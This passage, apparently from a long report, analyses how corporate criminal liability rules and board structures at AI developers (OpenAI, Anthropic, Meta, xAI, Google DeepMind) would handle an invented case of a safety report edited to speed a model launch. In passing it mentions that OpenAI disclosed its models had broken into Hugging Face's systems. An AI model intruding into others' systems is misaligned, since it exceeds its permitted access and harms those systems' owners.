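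American federal courts use vicarious liability in criminal law too. The Supreme Court approved this in 1909 in a case against the New York Central railroad. A company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Instructions to obey the law are no defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a local marketing fund. The threat broke antitrust law, and Hilton was convicted even though the agent had ignored company policy and direct orders.

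The false-record offence is easy to prove under this rule, because writing reports was part of the head of safety's job and the edit helped the company launch on time. The knowing-release offence is a little harder to prove, but a prosecutor could argue that the head of safety caused the release, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a prohibited act as if they had done it themselves.

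Vicarious liability removes the advantage of delegating decisions to junior employees, since any employee's act can count as the company's. Its weakness is that a company with excellent controls is as guilty as one with none. Controls still matter when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and when judges choose a sentence.

American courts have also added together what different employees know. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by cashing several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report such withdrawals and did not. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the duty to report them, the bank knew both, even if no single employee did. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their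 employees and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result. LexPlug's summary of the case explains that a jury could also infer that the bank broke the law wilfully from its "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

In the invented case, the engineer knew that the safeguard had failed and the chief executive knew that the model was being released. When their knowledge is combined, the company meets every requirement of the knowing-release offence, whether the head of safety was dishonest or careless.

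The doctrine works less well for intent. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. The court reasoned that adding up facts known to several innocent employees could make a company liable for fraud when nobody in it meant to deceive.

### Corporate culture and senior managers

Australia tried to avoid searching for a guilty individual by letting prosecutors prove a company's fault through its culture, under Part 2.5 of its federal Criminal Code of 1995. The company is responsible if its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. Culture means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, in the whole company or in the part where the offence happened. A company therefore cannot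 defend itself by pointing to a well-written policy that everyone ignores.

For offences of negligence, the Code also lets a court look at the company's conduct as a whole, adding together what many employees did. Evidence of negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it, which describes the invented case well.

The prosecutor would have to show that editing reports was normal or tolerated at the developer. If the head of safety had edited a report once, against everyone's expectations, the culture provisions might not apply. The prosecutor could instead rely on the actions of managers senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy, but the company has a defence if it took proper care to prevent the offence. Prosecutors have hardly used the culture provisions, as the Australian Law Reform Commission noted in 2020,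 so nobody knows how well they would work against a large company.

Britain has recently lowered how senior a person must be for their crime to count as the company's. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, called the Act Parliament's first significant change to the common law in this area.

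The rule now covers all offences. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that section 250 of the Act replaced section 196 and came into force on 29 June 2026. A company can also still be convicted under the older doctrine. Good compliance procedures are not a defence, although they are for the separate offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), prosecutors do not have to show that the crime was meant to benefit the company, whereas American prosecutors do. The firm noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the rule.

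A head of safety at an AI developer would probably be a senior manager. Under the official notes to the Act, as the law firm McDermott describes them, whether something is a "substantial part" of a company's activities depends on its importance to the business, and whether an AI developer's main product can go on sale depends on safety testing. According to the notes, the manager need not have had permission to commit the crime. As Travers Smith summarises them, it is enough that the act was of a type the manager was authorised to do, such as writing a safety report.

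The false-record charge would therefore probably succeed. The knowing-release charge is doubtful, because one senior manager has to commit the whole crime. A prosecutor could argue that the head of safety used the chief executive as an innocent agent. But prosecutors in the Barclays case had to make a similar argument about the executives and the finance committee, and the judge called the idea extraordinary.

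Companies also still have an incentive to push decisions down to employees below senior manager level. If a team leader with no wider role had edited the report, no senior manager would have committed an offence.

| Rule | False-record offence | Knowing-release offence |
|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | Probably not guilty: the head of safety answers to superiors | Not guilty: the chief executive did not know |
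| *Meridian* | Guilty only if the statute would otherwise fail | Guilty only if the statute would otherwise fail |
| American vicarious liability | Guilty | Probably guilty, if the head of safety caused the release |
| Collective knowledge | Adds nothing, because the offence requires intent | Guilty |
| Australian corporate culture | Guilty if the company encouraged or tolerated edited reports | Guilty if the company encouraged or tolerated such releases |
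| UK senior-manager rule | Probably guilty | Doubtful |

### French's argument that companies have intentions

These rules reflect different ideas of what a company is. Under the identification doctrine, a company borrows the mind of a person at the top. The Australian culture provisions suggest that a company can be at fault in a way that no individual is. The American philosopher Peter French defended a view of that kind in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that companies have intentions of their own. French's argument has five steps:

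1. Anything that acts intentionally can be morally responsible for what it does.
2. The same event can have several true descriptions, and it is an intentional act if, under at least one of them, somebody did it for a reason. French took this from the philosopher Donald Davidson. An executive's signature, for example, can also be a company's decision to buy a rival.
3. Every company has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of positions and powers, and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's, including its basic policies.
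4. When people act through this structure, it combines their separate acts and intentions into a decision made for the company's reasons. Those reasons may differ from the reasons of everyone involved.
5. The company therefore acts intentionally, and can itself be morally responsible.

French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join an international uranium cartel. One executive might vote for it because of a bribe and another to please a superior, but the company's reason for joining would still be to increase its profits.

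In *Corporations and Morality* (1982), Thomas Donaldson disputed the first step, arguing that moral responsibility requires the ability to weigh moral reasons as well as intention. A cat stalking a mouse acts intentionally, but nobody holds it morally responsible. French later stopped calling companies moral persons but still maintained that they act.

Manuel Velasquez attacked the fourth step in 1983. He argued that a person is responsible for an act when the same being forms the intention and moves its own body to carry it out. In a company, employees make all the movements, and each of them can refuse. Talk of corporate intention is then only a convenient way to describe what people do together, and blaming the company may let those people escape responsibility.

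The third step also gives a doubtful result in the invented case. The release was the company's act because the chief executive approved it through the proper procedure, but on French's account the head of safety's edit was not, because it broke company policy. The paper mill's environmental policy helped the mill in much the same way. Almost every company has a policy against falsifying records, so the account needs to include the policies that staff actually follow. Otherwise, companies can avoid responsibility by writing a policy against the act.

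### Three advisers and two questions

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more precise argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that forms beliefs about the world, has goals and acts on both. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. A cat can't judge its options in this way, but a company can, because its committees can read evidence and apply a safety framework. List and Pettit argue, against Velasquez, that a group can control what happens by making sure that one or another of its members carries out the task.

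They also had to show that a group's beliefs are more than just its members' beliefs. Suppose three advisers must decide whether a model is ready for release, which requires both adequate safeguards against misuse and adequate security against theft.

| | Misuse safeguards adequate? | Security adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
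| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. If the group votes on the two conditions, it recommends a release that two of the three advisers oppose. If it votes only on release, it refuses but has no shared reason to give the chief executive. The earlier example used three questions because each question can pass with one of the three advisers voting against it. Two questions therefore allow only two objectors, while a third lets the group recommend a release that every member opposes.

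In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight, and treats each statement in the same way, looking only at the votes on that statement.

The example of the three advisers shows why this is impossible. Two of them accept "the misuse safeguards are adequate", two accept "the security is adequate", and two accept "the safeguards and the security are not both adequate". Since the three statements have equal support, the rule requires the group to accept them all or reject them all. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the group would then hold that neither the safeguards nor the security is adequate and also that both are.

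A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This is a problem for any rule of attribution that depends on finding one person who shares the company's view. If the group recommends release, only adviser A believes what the group concluded, and in the earlier example nobody does. Combining the members' views doesn't help either. Collective knowledge works for facts because true facts cannot contradict each other, but combining these advisers' opinions would produce the view that the security is both adequate and inadequate.

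List and Pettit do not say which voting rule a company should use. For a decision that could cause severe harm, a company could sensibly require a majority on each condition and a separate majority for release. The group would sometimes refuse release without agreeing on a reason, but it could then discuss the disagreement and vote again.

A sceptic can accept the proof and still doubt that the group is an agent. People chose the voting rule and could change it, so perhaps they are responsible for what it produces. Pettit answered in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that individuals may have good excuses, such as pressure or limited information, for their small part in a serious wrong. If nobody can blame the group, people can arrange their work so that no one is fully responsible. The problem of many hands and the case for punishing executives personally both start from this difficulty.

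### Reading intent from systems

Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, has turned the idea of corporate intention into a test that a court could use. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company shows its intentions through the systems of conduct, policies and practices that it adopts and keeps. A system coordinates steps towards a goal, so a judge can ask what it was set up to achieve and what anyone running it would have to know, without first finding a guilty manager. The theory also covers automated processes, where there may be no human decision when the harm happens.

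This approach looks for evidence in what the company's procedures do, rather than in a bad culture. In the invented case, one secret edit would look like a lapse by one person. But suppose that every failed test went through a manager whose bonus depended on the launch date, that engineers had no other way to report, and that the company kept this arrangement after learning that reports had been changed on the way up. A court could then conclude that the company intended to keep bad results from its decision-makers.

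Australian consumer law is well suited to testing the theory because it lets courts find that a whole system of conduct is unconscionable, meaning seriously unfair, without identifying a particular victim. In *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld such a finding against a college whose students paid with government loans. Recruiters had an incentive to sign up people who would never study. When enrolments were falling, the college ended its telephone checks and stopped withdrawing inactive students before they became liable for the debt. Many people ended up with debts for courses they never took.

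The decision fits Bant's theory well, since removing the safeguards revealed so much about what the college was willing to accept. But the decision did not depend on the theory, because senior executives had known about the risks and the courts could attribute their knowledge to the college in the usual way. A case in which the system itself is the only evidence of intent would be a harder test of the theory.

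Proving what a system does can also be difficult. In 2018 the Full Federal Court overturned a finding that another college, Unique, had an unconscionable system, because evidence about a handful of students did not show how the college had treated thousands of others. A regulator investigating the AI developer would face the same problem if it had only one edited report. It would need the original results of many tests and the versions that reached the chief executive.

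## Who appoints the board and who can overrule it

A company's executives can change its systems, the board can replace the executives, and whoever appoints the directors can replace the board. At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, voting in proportion to the shares they own. The leading AI developers are set up differently. A charity appoints the board of OpenAI's operating company. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors and the founders choose the rest. One founder controls Meta, and two founders control Google DeepMind's parent company.

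### What a charter or a contract can fix

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise. Founders who want lasting control therefore write it into the charter, for example by creating shares with ten votes each, shares with no vote, or a single share that elects a fixed number of directors. These rights are hard to take away because the board must normally propose any charter amendment and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. If an amendment would harm the special rights of a class of shares, that class also votes separately, so a trust that holds the only share in its class can block the change.

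A contract is easier to make, but its power to bind a board has been disputed. In 2014, just before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, which covered most of what a board does. A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that these terms broke section 141(a), because a board that needs permission for nearly everything is not managing the company. The judge added that the founder could lawfully have obtained most of the same powers through the charter.

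Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis judgment within months by adding section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It lets a company promise its shareholders by contract that it will not act without their approval, or someone else's, as long as the charter could lawfully have contained the same promise. Directors still owe their fiduciary duties when they make or keep such a promise. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the pension fund had sued too late.

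Anyone can obtain a company's charter from the state, but a contract can stay private, and the parties can often change it without asking other shareholders. OpenAI's charter determines who appoints its directors, while a contract gives its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the right to approve or block certain actions.

### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary and chose its own members, so neither investors nor staff had the legal power to vote the directors out. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but got no seat on that board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

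On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned as the company's president the same day. Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire both men to run a new AI laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

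On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

OpenAI and its former directors give different accounts of why the board dismissed Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. According to the summary, the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that year that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. If that is right, the dispute did concern safety, because directors cannot oversee safety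 processes without accurate information about them.

The board lost because the company's staff could leave together and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the directors running a company with almost no employees. No court or shareholder overturned the dismissal. The directors also did little to win support. According to Brockman, only one member of the management team knew of the decision in advance, and the public explanation was brief. A board with a documented safety concern and a prepared successor might do better, but it would still have to persuade employees to stay.

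### The agreements with the attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That stake alone would not give the Foundation control, so the company's charter created special Class N shares for it.

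State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. Rob Bonta, whose office negotiated for California, stated in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The main ones for safety decisions are:

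- Directors: the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It also has the power to remove them, though the agreements do not call this power "sole".
- Changes to the structure: the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, create another class of shares that votes on directors, or weaken the Class N shares through a charter amendment.
- Safety and security: on these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
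- The SSC: this committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across OpenAI and can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release.
- Resources: the company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources that it reasonably needs, at no cost.
- Reports: the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and both organisations' leaders must meet the attorney general's office regularly.

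The rule on safety and security goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. How much it limits directors depends on what counts as a safety matter, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Suppose the company cuts two weeks of testing to launch before a rival. The directors may not consider revenue if this is a safety decision, but they may weigh revenue against safety if they can classify it as a product decision.

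The mission is also a loose standard. OpenAI's earlier mission statement referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the current one omits "safely". The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The current wording arguably still rules out clear cases, such as AI that kills people. In a close case, though, a director could defend either choice, since both delaying a useful model and releasing a risky one can harm humanity.

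Enforcement is another weakness. The Foundation owns far more than the 2% of shares needed to sue to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, but most of its own directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves. The attorneys general can more credibly hold OpenAI to account from outside. They can question OpenAI's leaders at the regular meetings, and the Foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of the company's mission or a reduction of its own Class N rights.

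### A committee, two boards and their shared members

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it made the SSC an independent board committee, without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, and the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

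The SSC stayed with the nonprofit in the 2025 restructuring, and the agreements required the company to give the committee a contractual right of approval. Section 122(18) probably makes such a contract lawful, since the Foundation is a shareholder. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had used its authority to delay models. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know whether the SSC must approve a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

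The two parties to the contract are also run by nearly the same people. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements. If those nine wanted to weaken the contract or replace the SSC's members, the other two directors could not outvote them. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would break the agreements with the attorneys general, but appointing more compliant members might not.

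One advantage of shared directors is that they hear what the company's management tells its board. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board but has a right to observe the company's board meetings. The agreements also require annual training for directors with duties to both organisations.

The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. The board meets that requirement if independence only means not working for OpenAI, since Altman is the only director who does. Critics apply a broader test that also counts other financial ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, also chairs OpenAI's audit committee. *OpenAI Report Card*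 adds that D'Angelo and Altman held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These ties give several directors commercial reasons to want OpenAI to grow, though they don't prove that any director has put private interests ahead of safety.

OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since the remaining directors all still sit on both boards.

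Christiano is unlikely to be a passive member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by verifiable behaviour and results. OpenAI can fairly cite his appointment as evidence that it wants serious criticism in the boardroom, but he has only one vote on a committee and one on a board of 11.

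The SSC's members also work part-time, so they need staff who can read test results and question engineers. The Foundation has hired people to run its grants, finances and operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. That may accurately describe who does the technical work, but a committee that depends on the company's staff for its information is poorly placed to discover what they have left out.

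The first annual report on the mission could answer some of these questions. OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, a few weeks before the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover how the SSC had used its authority, what staff it had and when it had learned of safety incidents.

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed paperwork in June 2026, and Brockman expected the sale in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The agreements would require the Foundation's written approval for any change that weakened its Class N shares. It is less clear whether the SSC's contract would also survive the sale, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen its terms.

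### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the Trust to give directors a reason to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, describes five classes of shares. Its Class N shares have almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control.

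| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
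| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust's Class T share let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of the seven. The other three are elected by a general vote in which the founders hold a majority. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with the New York Times, where a family trust's shares elect most of the board, though Anthropic's trustees are not a family and own no part of the business.

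The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They cannot veto a model's release or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They can replace their four directors with people who will veto the release or dismiss him. This power is strong but slow, so a model could be in public use before the new directors had read its test results.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic says the trustees choose in consultation with the company. This consultation will let the trustees know which candidates management dislikes, even if it gives management no veto.

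The Trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. So for about five months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could have won a vote against all of the Trust's directors.

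Taking away the Trust's power is difficult but possible. The charter in force before the share sale offered no way to convert the Class T share without the Trust's consent. However, when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The company had not published the full trust agreement by early October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in a dispute like the OpenAI crisis, in which OpenAI's employees had none.

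The founders' power has limits too. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four of the seven can direct the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Reuters' report on the filing, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, adds that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone else.

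Anthropic presents these arrangements as protection from investors who might want quick profits, and warns them that its decisions may lower the value of their shares. Mowshowitz accepts that the Trust looks like a good governance body but doubts that it is a safety body. The Trust's choices of director partly support this view. They include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. All three know how to run large organisations, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products safe, but none made a career in AI safety.

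So far, the Trust is publicly known to have used its power only to appoint directors. It has not had to remove one in a dispute over safety, so nobody knows whether the staff, founders and business partners would accept such a removal. The partners matter even though their shares have no general vote, just as Microsoft mattered at OpenAI in 2023 without a vote. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and several partners also supply chips, computing capacity or finance under contracts that set the conditions for payment. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

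### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. They give him about 60% of the votes, though he owns a much smaller share of the company, so he can elect or remove every director. The board can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board. Meta has argued that this structure lets it plan for the long term.

Other shareholders have repeatedly challenged Zuckerberg's control of Meta. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside investors supported an independent chair, but the proposal failed. Shareholders also tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, over Meta's resistance. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The votes might not have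 changed Meta's policy even if all shares had carried equal voting rights, but Zuckerberg never needed to persuade the shareholders on the losing side.

Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's. It had given up that status by May 2024, but this became public only when CNBC reported on state records more than a year later. No trust or foundation had the power to block the change. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, so SpaceX now appoints xAI's board. Control of SpaceX remained concentrated in Musk's hands after it sold shares to the public. A founder with this much control could stop a dangerous model faster than any committee. But if the founder wants to release it, the directors and staff can do little except advise against it or resign.

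A parent company can refuse to give its AI laboratory independence, as Google did with DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 after agreeing to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed who sat on it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like those that nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it depended on Google's money, and in 2019 the parent group had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

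In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would help build more capable systems more safely and responsibly. Google DeepMind's leaders now answer to Pichai, who answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes and can replace the board. Google DeepMind's staff can still argue for delaying a model, but no outside body has a legal right to take their side.

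## The board's legal duty to oversee safety

An AI developer's directors owe the company duties that a court can enforce, whether founders, a trust or a charity chose them. One is the oversight duty, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and to respond to those problems. Delaware's courts have developed this duty since 1996, and it binds the directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's operating company. Directors who breach it may have to pay damages themselves. But claimants must convince a court that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and claimants seldom succeed.

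### Decisions that courts leave to the board

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors who launch a product or accept a risk have informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Unless a claimant rebuts one of these presumptions, the court will not evaluate whether the decision was good.

The rule protects directors who act cautiously as well as those who take risks. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld the Market Basket supermarket chain's dismissal of its chief executive, who had produced strong profits but resisted the board's oversight. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* explains that directors may act on a credible risk without waiting for harm. A board that dismissed an AI developer's chief executive for withholding safety information would therefore be fairly safe in court, though the company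 might still lose its staff, as OpenAI nearly did.

A charter's exculpation clause can free directors from damages for gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In Delaware company law, gross negligence means something close to recklessness. Since 2022 the clause can also cover senior officers, except for claims made on the company's behalf. A claim for damages over poor oversight therefore usually fails unless the claimant can show that the directors were disloyal.

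Directors who relied on a manager or an expert have a further defence under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law. Pierluigi Matera, a professor of comparative law, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that this reliance must be informed. Matera's example is a board that lets an AI system monitor a critical risk and never checks whether relying on the system is still reasonable. The same argument would apply to a board that never questioned its head of safety.

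### A system for bad news

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors did not have to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. In 1996 the Court of Chancery went further and wrote that directors must try to make sure their company has an adequate reporting system. The case concerned Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court approved a settlement that cost Caremark's directors nothing, because only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Lawyers still call suits alleging that directors failed in this duty Caremark claims.

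The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and made it part of the duty of loyalty, which puts it beyond the reach of exculpation clauses. A claimant can show one of two things:

- The directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, so that they did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

In either case, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The claimants in *Stone* lost because their bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions.

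For years it was unclear how little a board could do and still pass this test. In 2015 a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit as a complaint about how well Blue Bell's controls had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

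Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, the duty to oversee would be "a chimera" if directors could leave reporting to managers' discretion where compliance is "essential and mission critical". Blue Bell also argued that it nominally followed food regulations, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains the judges' reasoning that a company can do this without its board monitoring food safety at all.

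The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it went to trial in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) describes the closing arguments that July. The judge, Nathan Cook, asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" about what managers should report could count as a food-safety reporting system. The defence lawyer replied that food-safety information had reached the board, and that even a complete failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were breaching their duty. Cook had not ruled by mid-August. If the defence is right that liability requires this knowledge, a board that has never thought about safety reporting could be better protected than one that considered it and did nothing.

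### Boeing's two lawsuits

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee for general risk but no committee for aircraft safety. According to a guest post on The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, the board also received no regular safety reports and did not act after the first crash. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim proceed. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and a set of reforms. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive.

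In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair, then failed to put them back or record the removal. Eight people had minor injuries, and regulators later alleged 97 rule violations. Shareholders sued again, but the court dismissed the claim in August 2026.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a very different board. It had discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the directors had received and called nearly all of them red flags, meaning warnings that the board had ignored in bad faith. The judge thought this risked turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

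Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, draw four conditions for a red flag from the decision:

1. The warning makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
2. The directors actually saw it.
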